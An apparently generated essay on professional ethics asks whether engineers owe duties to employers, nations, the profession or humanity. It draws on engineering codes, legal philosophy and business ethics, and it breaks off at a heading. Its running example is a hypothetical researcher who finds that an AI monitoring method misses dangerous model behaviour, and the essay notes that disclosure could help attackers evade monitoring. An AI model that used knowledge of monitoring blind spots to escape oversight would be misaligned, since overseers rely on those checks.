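# To whom engineers and scientists owe their professional duties when their employers and states compete

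## What it means to owe a professional duty to someone

Professional duties are the duties that come with an occupation, such as a doctor's duty to keep a patient's secrets or an engineer's duty to check a design before anyone builds it. Engineers and scientists mostly carry out these duties while working for companies, universities, armies or ministries, which compete with one another, as do the states they belong to. The codes of engineering societies require members to act as faithful agents of each employer and to hold public safety paramount. This leaves room for dispute about what an engineer owes to her employer's rivals or to people in other countries. The four main candidates for the party owed these duties are the employer, the nation, the profession (or some other group with a shared purpose), and humanity.

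In artificial intelligence, the interests of these candidates can conflict. A frontier laboratory, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that builds the most capable AI systems of its time. AI safety researchers, many of whom work inside such companies, try to find, measure or reduce the ways AI systems could cause serious harm. An outside evaluator is an independent organisation that tests a laboratory's models or investigates its incidents.

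### The shared flaw case

Suppose a safety researcher works at laboratory A, which uses software to monitor its models' written reasoning and actions for signs of danger. She discovers that this widely used method misses a dangerous behaviour. Laboratory B, a competitor in the same country, and laboratory C, in a rival state, use the same method. Her contract forbids her to disclose the finding.

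If she owes her duty to her employer, she should report the flaw within A, help fix A's monitoring, and tell B or C only if A agrees. If she owes it to her nation, she should make sure her government and laboratory B know about the flaw, and keep it from C unless better monitoring of C's models would make her own country safer. If she owes it to her profession, she should share the finding with other safety researchers through the field's usual channel, so that everyone who relies on the method, at C as well as at B, can check it. If she owes it to humanity, she should get the finding to whoever can use it to reduce the danger to people anywhere, and consider her contract and nationality only as far as they affect that danger.

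These are first approximations, and people who agree on the answer could still disagree about what to do. A loyal employee might urge A to tell B, arguing that a disaster at B would hurt the whole industry. Someone who thinks only of humanity might keep to the contract, fearing that laboratories will stop giving safety researchers close access to their models if the researchers break confidences. The case is hard partly because it raises four separate questions that are easy to confuse: whom does she owe, who benefits if she does her duty, what created the duty, and which duty takes priority when she cannot meet them all?

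### The company doctor

In a simpler example from medicine, a haulage company pays a doctor to examine one of its drivers and report whether he is fit to drive. Other road users, whom the doctor will never meet, may gain the most from an honest report. The doctor owes several duties to the driver, even though he did not hire her and may well dislike the result.

The American Medical Association's *Work-Related & Independent Medical Examinations* describes doctors in this position as having conflicting duties to the patient and the employer. Before asking the driver about his health, the doctor must tell him that she is acting as the company's agent. She must explain that her job is to assess him independently and objectively, and how her role differs from his own doctor's. She must keep his health information confidential by the usual professional standards. If she finds something important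 that she wasn't asked to look for, such as a suspicious lump, she must tell him and, where appropriate, suggest that he seek treatment.

The Association's companion opinion, *Industry-Employed Physicians & Independent Medical Examiners* (2022), allows the doctor to give the driver's personal information to a third party with his documented consent, or where the law requires it. Paying for the examination does not entitle the company to give that consent for him.

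The company doctor still owes the driver less than his own doctor would. Under *Patient-Physician Relationships* (2022), the Association's opinion on ordinary treatment, a treating doctor should place the patient's welfare above her obligations to others. The company doctor's relationship with the driver is mostly limited to one examination. Baum (2005), in *Independent Medical Examinations*, found that American courts were split on whether an examination that someone else has requested and paid for creates a legal duty of care to the person examined. The majority rule was that it creates a limited doctor–patient relationship, enough to support some malpractice claims.

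So we can't determine whom a professional owes a duty just from who pays her or who benefits from her work. In the shared flaw case, A pays the researcher's salary, and a repair at C would benefit C's customers and perhaps everyone else. Both facts matter, but it takes a further argument to show that she owes A her silence or owes C's customers a warning.

### Directed duties

A directed duty is owed to someone in particular, called its addressee. The addressee has a claim to have the duty performed, can complain if it isn't, and can perhaps waive it. Not all duties are directed. As the entry on rights in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a rich person may have a duty to give some of his wealth to charity without owing it to any specific person. If he gives nothing, he does wrong, but he doesn't wrong anyone. Breaking a directed duty wrongs the addressee and normally calls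 for an apology and compensation.

De Kenessey (2024), in *Two concepts of directed obligation*, argues that the everyday word "owe" covers two relations, which philosophers have mostly treated as one. His example is a promise to send a friend comments on a draft by Friday. The promise gives the promiser a reason to send the comments that does not depend on how much good they would do. The friend can cancel the promise by calling to say that a new draft is coming. If the promiser's child needs to go to the hospital on Friday, he ought to break the promise, but he still has to explain himself and try to make it up to the friend. De Kenessey calls this the constraint relation, and it supplies one of the reasons that go into a decision.

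His other relation, accountability, depends on whether breaking the promise was right. If the promiser spent Friday playing video games, the friend may fittingly demand the comments, resent their absence and decide whether to forgive. A bystander may feel indignant, but only the friend may fittingly feel resentment. If the promiser broke the promise because of the trip to the hospital, the friend has no grounds for resentment, because breaking it was right.

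Even if the researcher was right, all things considered, to tell B about the flaw, Laboratory A may still have had a claim to her silence. If it did, it could ask her for an explanation and perhaps for some redress, though on de Kenessey's account it could not fittingly resent what she did. Whether she owed A her silence is therefore a separate question from whether she was right to speak.

A person can benefit from a duty without holding a claim to it. In an example from a 1955 essay by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, retold in Pomona College's teaching notes on the essay, X promises Y to look after Y's mother. The mother gets the care, but only Y can insist on it or call it off. Hart concluded that a right consists in control over another person's duty, a view philosophers call the will theory. Its opponents, the interest theorists, hold that the function of a right is to serve its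 holder's interests.

The will theory does not account for rights that their holders cannot waive, such as the right not to be a slave, or for the rights of infants, who cannot control anyone's duty. The interest theory has trouble explaining why some people with a great deal at stake have no claim. For example, a woman has a strong interest in the lottery paying out on her husband's winning ticket, but only he has a right to the payment.

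This dispute bears on whether anyone can owe a duty to humanity. A company can release an employee from a promise of silence, and a government can often waive a rule that it made for its own protection, but no office can grant such a release on humanity's behalf. On the will theory, then, humanity as a body seems a poor candidate for being owed a duty. A defender of the idea can answer that the claim belongs to each person whom the flaw endangers. Most of us think of the duty not to kill in this way, as one we owe to every person separately. One person's consent to run a risk would then release the researcher only from her duty to that person. The idea is easier to defend on the interest theory, since people plainly have an interest in not being harmed. The duty may instead resemble the duty to give to charity, in that the researcher would do wrong by keeping quiet but nobody in particular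 could say that she had wronged them.

### What creates a duty

Philosophers distinguish duties that everyone owes to everyone from duties that depend on a relationship or on something a person has done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* calls the first kind natural duties and the second special obligations. At least four things in the researcher's case might create or trigger a duty.

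The plainest source of a professional duty is a promise. She signed a contract, and A relied on that contract when it showed her its models. She owes the duty to the party she made the promise to, regardless of who else might gain.

Fair play is a less familiar source of duty. People who benefit from a cooperative scheme while others accept its restrictions owe those others a share of the burden. Hart's essay describes such a duty, which doesn't require a promise. If safety researchers at B and C regularly share their findings, and researchers at A have built on them, those at A may owe them findings in return. This depends on whether the laboratories actually have such a scheme, and one among domestic laboratories would create no duty to C.

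Role obligations are those a person has because of a position she holds, such as engineer, employee or citizen. Simmons (2012), in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles*, quotes the philosopher Michael Hardimon's definition in order to dispute his account. On that definition, a role obligation is a moral requirement attached to an institutional role, the role's function fixes its content, and its force comes from the role. A lot then depends on what the researcher's job is for. If A created the post to protect itself from accidents and lawsuits, the post's function suggests that she owes her duty to A. If a safety researcher's function is to protect people from AI systems, and A is merely where she does it, the function suggests that she owes her duty to those people. *Ethics & Professional Responsibility*, a textbook chapter from Cleveland State University, takes the second view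 of engineers, who are to put the public's welfare before the company's finances just as a doctor is to put her patient's health before the hospital's finances. The comparison is persuasive about priorities, but the public, unlike a patient, is not one person who can consent and complain.

A well-known objection to role obligations is that the commandant of a Nazi concentration camp had a role with expectations attached, but no moral duty to meet them. Hardimon replies that a role people have not chosen binds them only if they would accept it on reflection as meaningful, rational or good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions this reply. If the role's goodness is what matters, the imagined acceptance adds nothing, and goodness does not seem to be enough either. If neighbours start an excellent reading group and declare everyone on the west side of town a member, they do not oblige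 anyone to attend. Voluntarists conclude that people acquire special obligations only through their own voluntary acts. This view treats the researcher's employer and nation differently, because she chose to join A but, like most people, probably did not choose her country.

Special knowledge seems to put people in a position to carry out an ordinary duty, rather than being a further source of professional duty. In the usual example, a man in a bar knows that someone has poisoned the drink of the woman beside him, so he must tell her. His knowledge and his seat allow him to help, but his duty is the ordinary one to aid a person in danger, and anyone else who knew would have it too. If the researcher's duty to warn is of this kind, a cleaner who read and understood her notes would share it. If it comes from her role, it binds her in a way that it does not bind the cleaner, and might require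 her to look for flaws that nobody has noticed yet.

One post can create duties to several parties, so knowing the source of a duty is not always enough to determine to whom it is owed. A philosophy professor, for example, has obligations to students, colleagues and the profession. A safety researcher's post might likewise give her duties to A, other researchers and the public.

### When duties conflict

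Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes alone, think the only fundamental duty is to bring about the most good. Loyalty to an employer or a country is then at best a useful habit, to be dropped whenever that does more good. On this view the four answers don't really compete, because humanity's good is the goal and the other three are proposals for how to reach it. Deontologists disagree, and many hold that a person should sometimes keep a promise even though she could do more good by breaking it (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011, *Deontological ethics*).

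Those who accept that duties to particular parties carry their own weight still have to explain what happens when two such duties conflict. Some philosophers, called specificationists, say they never do, because each right has built-in exceptions. A full statement of A's right to confidentiality, for example, might exclude the concealment of grave dangers, so a researcher who disclosed one would not infringe A's right. Critics reply with the example of a man who eats a stranger's pie to keep from starving. He was entitled to eat it, but he should still apologise, and pay if he can, which is hard to explain unless he infringed the stranger's right. If the critics are correct, a researcher who rightly breaks her contract with A still owes A something, perhaps an explanation.

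*Balancing, Shielding, Filtering* (Russell, 2025) compares three models of how a role affects the reasons a person may act on. In the balancing model, a role adds some reasons for the person to weigh alongside the existing ones. In the shielding model, a role supplies its own moral code and excludes all reasons outside it. Russell prefers the filtering model, in which a role rules out some ordinary reasons and leaves others in force.

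Russell's main example is Linda Keen, who headed Canada's nuclear safety regulator in 2007. Inspectors found that the reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, lacked earthquake-safe emergency generators for its cooling pumps. Keen put the risk of a major failure at one in a thousand, a thousand times the level international standards allow. But the reactor also made isotopes for medical scans and cancer treatment, and hospitals were running short. Keen refused to let it restart because her office had authority to consider only nuclear safety. Parliament then overruled her by emergency legislation, which she agreed it had every right to do. Russell thinks Keen acted correctly even if Parliament's decision was better overall, because it was the job of elected representatives to weigh the considerations her role excluded.

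Russell finds another case harder. In 1973 two lawyers in New York State learned from their client, Robert Garrow, where he had hidden the bodies of two teenagers he had killed. They kept the secret for months while the parents begged for news. Russell is inclined to think that they were obliged to, because a defendant needs a lawyer he can speak to freely. But only the lawyers could weigh that need against the families' anguish, because nobody else knew what they knew.

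The researcher at A starts out in a position closer to the lawyers' than to Keen's, because no legislature, regulator or rival laboratory can weigh the flaw until she or A tells someone. Her secret also differs importantly from the lawyers', since Garrow's victims were already dead, while the harm that the monitoring method might let through has not happened yet.

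## What the written codes say about employer, public and nation

Engineers have argued for about 150 years over whether to write down which of their duties comes first. In 1877 Gabriel Leverich, secretary of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), asked its board to declare it unprofessional for an engineer to stay in a job after his employer overruled him about a serious risk to life or property. The board refused, resolving that it would be "inexpedient" for the society to tell members what their duties were in private practice. According to Hoke (2007), the society's general counsel, its leaders believed that no respectable engineer would let business override his concern for the public, so a rule was unnecessary and perhaps insulting.

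### From the client's interests to the public's safety

Engineers wanted the standing of doctors and lawyers, who had professional codes. The American Institute of Electrical Engineers, a forerunner of today's IEEE, adopted one in March 1912. *Engineering Codes of Ethics* (Luegenbiehl and Davis, 1992) reprints it. Members were to consider "the protection of a client's or employer's interests" their "first professional obligation". An engineer who found a dangerous defect had to make every effort to remedy it and bring it to the attention of his client or employer, but the code named no one else for him to tell. If the enterprise itself proved questionable, he was to leave it. He could not publish information obtained from an employer without express permission, and he was to keep technical criticism out of the newspapers.

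Under these rules, the researcher in the shared flaw case would report the flaw within A, and perhaps resign if A behaved badly enough, but she would not tell B. Luegenbiehl and Davis think the early codes were written mainly for consultants, who had many clients and did not depend on any one of them. A consultant could leave a bad client much more easily than a salaried engineer could leave a job. The 1912 code nevertheless stayed essentially unchanged until 1950, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics*.

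The civil engineers finally adopted a code in September 1914. Its first article made it unprofessional to act for clients "otherwise than as a faithful agent or trustee", the source of the faithful agent clause in later codes. Most of the other articles protected engineers from one another, for example by forbidding them to undercut a colleague's fees once they knew what he was charging. The code did not mention the public. Hoke explains this omission in the same way as the vote of 1877, by arguing that the engineers still regarded public safety as a matter of personal honour. On that account, the omission does not mean they thought clients mattered more than public safety.

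The omission could still change what an engineer was allowed to do. Hoke (2014) imagines a company that hires an engineer to check how it disposes of manufacturing waste. She finds that the company is breaking the law. It accepts her report and reminds her that she has signed a confidentiality agreement. She has reason to think the company will do nothing and that the public may suffer, but she keeps quiet. Hoke judges that her silence might have been acceptable under the 1914 code. It would have violated the code in force in 2014, which had the same faithful agent clause but put public safety above it.

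Critics complained almost at once that the first codes focused too much on employers and fellow engineers. In response, the American Association of Engineers, which hoped to admit engineers of every kind, used its 1924 code to tell the engineer to regard "his duty to the public welfare as paramount to all other obligations". The code had little effect at the time, and the major societies adopted similar language only half a century later.

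The codes also contradicted one another. The civil engineers forbade a member to take payment from anyone but his client, while the electrical engineers allowed it if the client agreed. The Engineers' Council for Professional Development, which the main societies jointly sponsored, tried to produce a single code for the whole profession, and all eight major engineering organisations adopted or assented to its canons in 1947. The canons included a duty to have "due regard" for the public's safety and health. This went further than the 1914 code, but an engineer could have due regard for both and still decide that the client's interests outweighed them. The wording has mostly disappeared, but the Institute of Transportation Engineers was still using it in 2019, according to the side-by-side comparison in *U.S. Codes of Ethics* (2019) from NCEES, the council of American licensing boards.

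The paramount clause became standard in the 1970s. ASCE's board adopted it in 1976, and the Council's 1977 revision made it the first of seven canons: "Engineers shall hold paramount the safety, health and welfare of the public". The faithful agent clause came fourth. The Council revised its code partly because societies that had agreed to the 1947 canons were drifting back to their own rules.

In the same decade the American government was forcing engineering societies to drop their restrictions on competition. ASCE removed its rules against supplanting and underbidding colleagues to comply with a Department of Justice decree, and a federal court struck the ban on competitive bidding from the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers. I doubt the dates are enough to show that the societies began to emphasize the public because they could no longer protect their members' fees.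 The 1924 code had both a paramount clause and restrictions on price competition, and it listed those restrictions among the engineer's duties to the public, on the theory that cheap engineering would be bad engineering.

### How the current codes rank public and employer

The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) still lists duties to both the public and the employer among its fundamental canons, with the public first and the employer fourth. An engineer whose judgment is overruled in circumstances that endanger life or property must notify her employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". One rule forbids her to reveal information without consent, except where the law or the code authorises or requires it. Another forbids her to disclose confidential information about an employer's technical processes without consent, and lists no other exception.

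Schwartz (2017), NSPE's general counsel, reads the exception broadly in *Engineering Society Codes of Ethics*. He argues that an employer's restrictions cannot prevent an engineer from taking information about a danger to the public to the appropriate parties or authorities, and that acting as a faithful agent does not mean blind obedience. He concedes, however, that "appropriate authorities" is vague. An engineer worried about a building can usually find out who inspects buildings, but it is much less obvious whom the researcher should tell about a weakness in a method for monitoring AI models. The notification rule also applies only after someone has overruled her. If A's managers accept her finding, repair their own system and tell nobody else, it isn't clear that they have overruled her.

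Members of the IEEE, the engineering institute that grew out of the 1912 body, agree to hold public safety paramount and "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". The duty to disclose applies even if nobody has overruled them. The 1979 code had a faithful agent clause, which required loyalty to the employer to conform with the rest of the code, but the current code has no such clause. The paramount wording is fairly recent. In the version online in 2015, members accepted responsibility for decisions "consistent with" public safety. The present text does not specify who should receive the disclosure, or what a member should do if it would break a contract.

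While drafting its 2018 code, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computing professionals, changed its description of the public good from "a primary consideration" to "the primary consideration" (ACM, 2017). The adopted preamble keeps the stronger wording. Donald Gotterbarn, who co-chaired the society's ethics committee, warned in Help Net Security's *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession* that the code was not an algorithm for solving ethical problems.

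The software engineering code that the two computing bodies wrote together in 1999 probably fits the researcher's work best of all these texts. IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics* requires software engineers to act in the best interests of their client and employer, "consistent with the public interest". The same condition limits confidentiality. An engineer must not promote any interest adverse to her employer unless "a higher ethical concern is being compromised", in which case she should inform the employer or another appropriate authority. She must also disclose to appropriate persons or authorities any actual or potential danger to users or the public that she reasonably believes to be associated with software, whether or not the software is her own.

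That is close to an instruction for the researcher to warn B. "Appropriate persons" could easily include the engineers who run B's monitoring, since they can fix the monitoring. She would still have to decide whether A could warn B for her, and whether a missed behaviour is a potential danger or only a disappointing test result. The preamble leaves such questions to her judgment. Where standards conflict, she is to act in the way most consistent with the spirit of the code.

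ASCE went further and ranked the parties to whom engineers owe duties. Its old code made public safety paramount but did not rank the other principles, so a member could not tell whether truthfulness came before a client's confidences. ASCE (2020) explains that the new code groups duties by party. ASCE's *Code of Ethics* puts society first, followed by the natural and built environment, the profession, clients and employers, and peers. If duties conflict, the duty to the higher-ranked party prevails, and protecting the public's health, safety and welfare comes before everything else.

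ASCE's ranking gives engineers a procedure for choosing between duties, and it settles Hoke's waste case quickly. It also shows why other societies might hesitate to rank duties. ASCE lists sharing knowledge with other engineers as a duty to the profession, which ranks third, and keeping an employer's proprietary information confidential as a duty to the employer, which ranks fourth. Taken literally, the ranking would require an engineer to give away her employer's trade secrets whenever a colleague elsewhere could learn from them. ASCE surely did not intend this, and she could cite the duty to reject unfair competition as a reason to refuse. But she would then be relying on her own judgment, which the ranking was supposed to make less necessary.

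The ranking also doesn't resolve conflicts between members of the same group. An engineer whose design protects one town by flooding another owes both towns the same top-ranked duty. This is a serious gap when the interests of the public at home conflict with those of the public abroad.

### Who counts as the public

The codes rely heavily on the word "public" but do not define it. The philosopher Michael Davis defines the public as people whose lack of information, skill or time to deliberate leaves them vulnerable to the power an engineer exercises for a client or employer. Whether someone belongs to the public therefore depends on her position with respect to a particular danger, not on whether she is a customer, a citizen or a stranger.

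The Challenger disaster shows how this definition differs from ordinary usage. On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's boosters, recommended against launching the next morning because cold might stop the rubber seals from working. The company's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, agreed with them until his boss asked him to think like a manager. He then approved the launch, and all seven people aboard died. The astronauts were highly trained and flew for Thiokol's client, so in ordinary speech they would hardly be called "the public". Davis's definition includes them because they did not know about the argument over the seals and could not weigh the risk for themselves.

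Foreigners easily meet this definition, which doesn't mention borders. Someone who uses C's models in a rival state may know as little about monitoring as a user in A's own country, and may be just as exposed if the monitoring fails. The ACM's draft principle in Communications of the ACM, under which members would acknowledge "that all people are stakeholders in computing", is at least as broad. Calling people stakeholders is weaker than holding their safety paramount, but it would be odd to call all people stakeholders and then exclude most of them from the public good.

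It is less clear whether the researcher's public includes customers of rival firms, who are vulnerable to someone's engineering but perhaps not to hers. B's engineers chose the monitoring method and run it, so B's customers seem to be their public. If the researcher invented the method and encouraged others to adopt it, her work affects those customers too, and the definition includes them. If she merely found a fault in a method that came from elsewhere, they belong to her public only if knowing about a danger counts as a form of power over the people it threatens.

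I think the codes lean towards the view that an engineer owes something to people who depend on other engineers' work. Under the guidelines that accompanied the 1977 canons, engineers were to inform the proper authority if they observed conditions they believed would endanger public safety, whoever had created them. The software engineering code has a similar disclosure rule. Both rules make more sense on this view.

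The strangest result is that rival experts can count as members of the public. C's safety researchers are as skilled as the researcher at A and may have plenty of time, but they lack information about the flaw until someone tells them. Lacking skill, time or information is enough, so they are members of the public with respect to this danger if it threatens them, just as a doctor is a patient when someone else operates on her. Once they know about the flaw, they stop being members of the public and become engineers with a public of their own to protect. The researcher at A might therefore owe C's experts a warning as people in danger without owing them anything as colleagues.

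The definition would be too broad if it covered vulnerability to any kind of loss. For example, company B's managers lack information about company A's next product, and its launch may hurt them badly, but nobody thinks A's engineers should warn them. The codes avoid this problem by protecting the public's safety, health and welfare. Safety and health clearly exclude a competitor's profits, but welfare is vague enough that an engineer could use it to make a bad argument for leaking a product plan.

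### The nation in the codes

None of these American codes lists the nation as a party to whom engineers owe duties. The nation appears mainly as a source of law, and the codes often rank obeying the law below protecting the public. ASCE's code places compliance with the legal requirements where an engineer works among duties to the profession, which rank below the duty to protect the public. The software engineering code requires engineers to obey the law in their work, except in rare cases where this would go against the public interest.

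NSPE's *History of the Code of Ethics for Engineers* records that in 1966 the society let members submit competitive tenders abroad where local law or practice required them, although it forbade them to bid against each other at home. The society deleted this exception, known as the "When in Rome" clause, eighteen months later. The dispute was about fees, not loyalty, but it suggests some discomfort with duties that vary by country.

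The Chinese Institute of Engineers took a very different approach in the creed it adopted in 1941, during the war with Japan. The creed began with a duty to follow the state's policies on defence and economic construction. It also placed the nation's interests above everything else and asked engineers to be willing to sacrifice their freedom for the nation. Under such a creed, whether a researcher should warn a laboratory in a rival state would depend on whether the warning served her country. A creed written during an invasion is weak evidence of what Chinese engineers believe they owe today, but it does show that an engineering body can put the nation first in writing, and that the American order of duties is a choice.

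The gap between the two may be narrower in practice than in the texts. An American engineer who reports a danger to the "proper authorities" will normally report it to authorities in her own country. Even if the paramount clause covers people everywhere, none of the codes directs her to notify a foreign government or a foreign competitor. Her government, which has no engineering code to follow, would then decide whether C hears about the flaw.

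### What happens to engineers who break a code

Wyoming was the first American state to license engineers, in 1907, and Montana was the last, in 1947, according to Decatur Professional Development (2025), which sells training courses to engineers. Licensing gives the rules some force. An engineer who seals plans that she isn't competent to judge can lose her licence, as Schwartz notes, and her society may suspend or expel her. NSPE has some influence over licensing through its state societies. It also runs a Board of Ethical Review, which answers members' questions about hard cases and publishes its opinions.

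Most American engineers do not have a licence. State laws commonly exempt those who work for industrial companies on the companies' own products, a rule known as the industrial exemption. Elden, an IEEE member who has campaigned against the exemption, argues in *IEEE's Engineers and Technologists Must Have Their Own Professional Engineering Society* that such laws, along with the admission of business members to the 1912 institute's board, took away engineers' independent standing to protect the public. His account is partisan, but the exemption does remove the threat of losing a licence for many of the engineers who depend most on a single employer.

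The societies themselves rarely discipline members. Luegenbiehl and Davis judged that a society was unlikely to expel or even formally censure a member who broke its code, and that she had little to fear beyond her own conscience and the bad opinion of people who knew what she had done. They regarded the codes as closer to moral rules than to statutes, and thought the codes' authority came from an agreement among professionals.

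The codes are even harder to enforce against AI researchers. No American state requires a licence to do AI research, and membership of the ACM or IEEE is voluntary. The software engineering code is written to cover anyone "claiming to be or aspiring to be a software engineer", but a society can expel only its own members. The codes do not bind the laboratories either. NSPE notes that its code applies to real persons, who set the policies of businesses, and the software code's rule against punishing people who raise ethical concerns is addressed to managers.

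A code without penalties can still help someone. The researcher could show A's managers the clause on disclosure and point out that she is asking for what her profession already expects, which is easier than defending a purely personal scruple. But courts can enforce her contract. She will probably face no consequences for keeping quiet when the code requires her to speak, but A may dismiss or sue her for speaking when her contract requires silence, unless some law protects the disclosure. Her incentives therefore favor her employer, although every current code described here puts the public first.

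## The case for the employer

The codes rank the employer below the public, but the duty to the employer governs most of an engineer's ordinary work. Its defenders think it should govern many hard cases too. They argue that employees have promised their service, that shared work depends on trust, that managers can weigh things a specialist doesn't see, and that people outside the firm benefit when rival firms compete hard.

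### Consent and promise

The researcher in the shared flaw case promised to keep laboratory A's secrets when she took her job there. According to the argument from consent, she owes it to A to keep that promise if she made it freely, A relied on it, and it did not require her to do anything wrong. She owes this even when breaking the promise would do slightly more good.

A researcher's consent to her employer's confidentiality clause is probably more genuine than most. *Ethics for Adversaries* (Applbaum, 2000), which examines the arguments that lawyers, politicians and business people give for harming others in their work, distinguishes consenting to a practice from merely expecting it. *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (Heath, 2007) quotes Applbaum's example of someone who buys a used car expecting the dealer to hide its defects. The buyer has not given the dealer permission to lie, especially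 if the other dealers are no better. A researcher who read the clause and could have worked elsewhere did more than expect confidentiality to be required; she agreed to it.

The third premise is harder to establish. Applbaum points out that a promise to wrong another person has no moral force, whether the person making it is hired to kill or to lie. He imagines a country, Roland, whose citizens act only as trustees for others, never for their own advantage. As trustees, they sell worthless paintings, lobby for the right to dump poisons and help debtors escape their debts. Everyone in Roland feels virtuous, but the victims suffer exactly as they would in a country of selfish people.

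So if the researcher would wrong B's customers by keeping quiet about the flaw, her promise to A can't make her silence right. If she would only be failing to help them, the promise probably still binds her, because people may usually give up some opportunities to help strangers in exchange for a job. Her consent doesn't determine which is the case. The argument from consent is much stronger for A's prices, launch dates and model designs, which she can keep secret without endangering anyone.

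### Trust inside the firm

Heath argues that people owe each other more within a firm than in the market. Competition protects customers who can go elsewhere, but a colleague or subordinate has less protection and depends more on other people's restraint. His simplest illustration is litter on the subway. Each passenger who gets off is tempted to leave a newspaper behind, but if they all do, they all ride in dirty cars. A norm against littering makes everyone better off, although each passenger would still gain by breaking it.

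Confidentiality at A works in a similar way. Any one researcher might gain credit, or do some good, by sharing a finding outside A. If many of them did, engineers would stop writing down what had gone wrong. This would hurt safety researchers more than most, because they need colleagues to share embarrassing results. If the people who train a model expect the safety team to tell competitors about the model's faults, they will show the team less, and some dangers will go unnoticed. This is the best reason to think that confidentiality at A serves more than A's profits.

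*The Sniper and the Psychopath* (2022), a philosophical defence of the weapons industry, argues that even an arms maker that cares only about profit has reason to deal honestly from day to day. Principled business practices, it says, lead more people to trust one another, and everyone gains from that trust.

However, trust doesn't require absolute secrecy. If everybody at A knew that a colleague might report a grave danger to outsiders after managers had refused to deal with it, some people would become more guarded, but perhaps not many if such cases were rare. Colleagues also trust one another to speak up. The engineers who run A's monitoring would be entitled to feel let down if the researcher had found the flaw and said nothing to them.

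### What managers can see

The researcher understands the flaw better than anyone else at A, but she may not know that A's lawyers are already negotiating an exchange of safety information with B, or that another team is about to replace the method. She may also misjudge whether an announcement would teach attackers how to evade monitoring at all three laboratories. Her managers hear from the lawyers, the security team and the other researchers. If the managers have more of the relevant information and weigh it competently, A will make better decisions when specialists report what they know and let managers choose.

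Applbaum calls this kind of arrangement a division of moral labour. People in different roles attend to different considerations, and together they are supposed to cover everything that matters. He asks its defenders to show how the partial efforts add up to a good result. He also denies that a good arrangement automatically gives its members good reasons. A society may benefit from conflicting beliefs, for example, but that gives nobody a reason to adopt a false one.

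For decisions about A's own systems, such as when to repair the monitoring, the efforts plausibly add up. The decision about whether to warn B is different, because nobody at A is responsible for B's customers. Linda Keen, the Canadian nuclear regulator, by contrast, could leave the shortage of medical isotopes to Parliament because Parliament was responsible for the patients too. A's managers may know more about how speaking would harm A and have no particular reason to consider how silence would harm others. Schwartz adds that many engineers work under managers who have no technical training, so the people with the wider view may not understand the danger.

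*The Sniper and the Psychopath* applies the division of moral labour to a whole industry. It argues that arms makers choose their customers best when they act selfishly, and that in doing so they supply everyone else with the means of defence and leave them free to have better motives. This might be true under the conditions the paper specifies, but Applbaum wants to see the mechanism behind claims of this sort. Weapons sold for profit can also reach people who use them to attack.

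### Competition that benefits outsiders

According to the adversary argument, the researcher needn't ask whether helping A is good for the world, because hard competition between A and its rivals will produce good results that none of them intends. Heath gives one of the most careful accounts of how this could happen. When a slower runner starts to train, faster runners have to train as well to stay ahead. If everyone trains equally, the most talented runner still wins, and they have all given up more time. Runners as a group would be better off if nobody trained, but spectators get a better race. Likewise, a price war hurts sellers, but it helps buyers and produces prices that reflect how scarce things are.

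Once one runner takes steroids, the others must follow or lose. Training puts the same pressure on them, but steroids damage their health. Heath concludes that a competition is healthy when its benefits to outsiders exceed the competitors' losses, and that rules rather than good motives keep it healthy. In Hungary in 1994, some paprika makers improved the colour of their paprika by grinding in old paint, much of which contained lead. Other firms had to do the same to keep up, and the country suffered an epidemic of lead poisoning.

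Since the law can't anticipate every such trick, Heath thinks firms have moral duties beyond obeying it. They must not profit from market failures, which include pushing costs onto outsiders and exploiting customers' ignorance. They must not cheat, hunt for loopholes or lobby against rules that would correct a market failure. These duties hold even when a competitor violates them. The pressure to copy the competitor might excuse a firm that gives in, but it doesn't justify what the firm does.

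Heath admits that no real market meets the textbook conditions for efficiency, and that fixing one imperfection may not help while others remain. Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, argues that the approach therefore gives managers no usable guidance in real markets. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to derive exact duties from economic theory, but one can see what was wrong in the paprika case without a model of a perfect market.

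Applbaum sets a higher standard than Heath. He thinks someone who harms another person in a competition should be able to give her a reason she could reasonably accept, and that good results overall are usually not enough. He thinks the most promising defence is fair play, which is roughly the idea that those who willingly benefit from a competition can't complain when others use the tactics it permits. A could offer that defence to laboratory B after undercutting its prices, but not to a bystander injured by B's model, since she never entered the competition. Applbaum also warns that a government can be right to allow something that is wrong to do. A state might sensibly let laboratories keep secrets because policing them would be worse, and A might still be wrong to keep this one.

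### Whether a race in dangerous technology qualifies

A competition between AI laboratories meets some of the conditions on which the adversary argument depends and fails others:

- Outsiders should gain from the rivalry. They often do, since laboratories that compete on price and quality give people cheaper and better tools.
- The competitors should bear the costs. This condition fails, because a serious accident could injure people who never used any laboratory's products. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, a review of Heath's 2014 book, quotes him as saying that companies which paid all their costs would have no further social responsibility for the environment. No laboratory could pay for a large enough disaster.
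- Buyers should be able to judge what they are buying. They can judge whether a model writes good code, but not whether the laboratory's monitoring works.
- Somebody should enforce the rules on every competitor. A and B answer to the same courts and regulators, while C answers to a different state.
- A firm that behaves well should be able to survive. This is doubtful if being careful means falling behind. An arms race is Heath's own example of a competition that makes everyone steadily worse off.

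The adversary argument therefore gives the researcher a good reason to keep A's product plans from B, but little reason to keep the flaw from it. A's best reply is that it paid for the research. If rivals get every safety finding free, laboratories may spend less on safety research. That would justify A in asking B for money or findings in return, but not in leaving B's customers in danger if B refused. A's managers may add that the world is safer if the more careful laboratory stays ahead, but that depends on how the others respond.

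The argument also may not apply to engineers at all. Heath says that management and law students read Sun-Tzu's *The Art of War* while engineers and medical interns don't, because only the first two are preparing to work in adversarial institutions. Schwartz likewise denies that engineers are "hired guns". Lawyers can at least point to a judge who will hear the other side, but the argument is controversial even for them. According to Jotwell, the first generation of philosophers who wrote on legal ethics tended to agree with Applbaum that a lawyer still has to justify her conduct in ordinary moral terms, though a second generation took a different approach.

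### Whether a company can deserve loyalty

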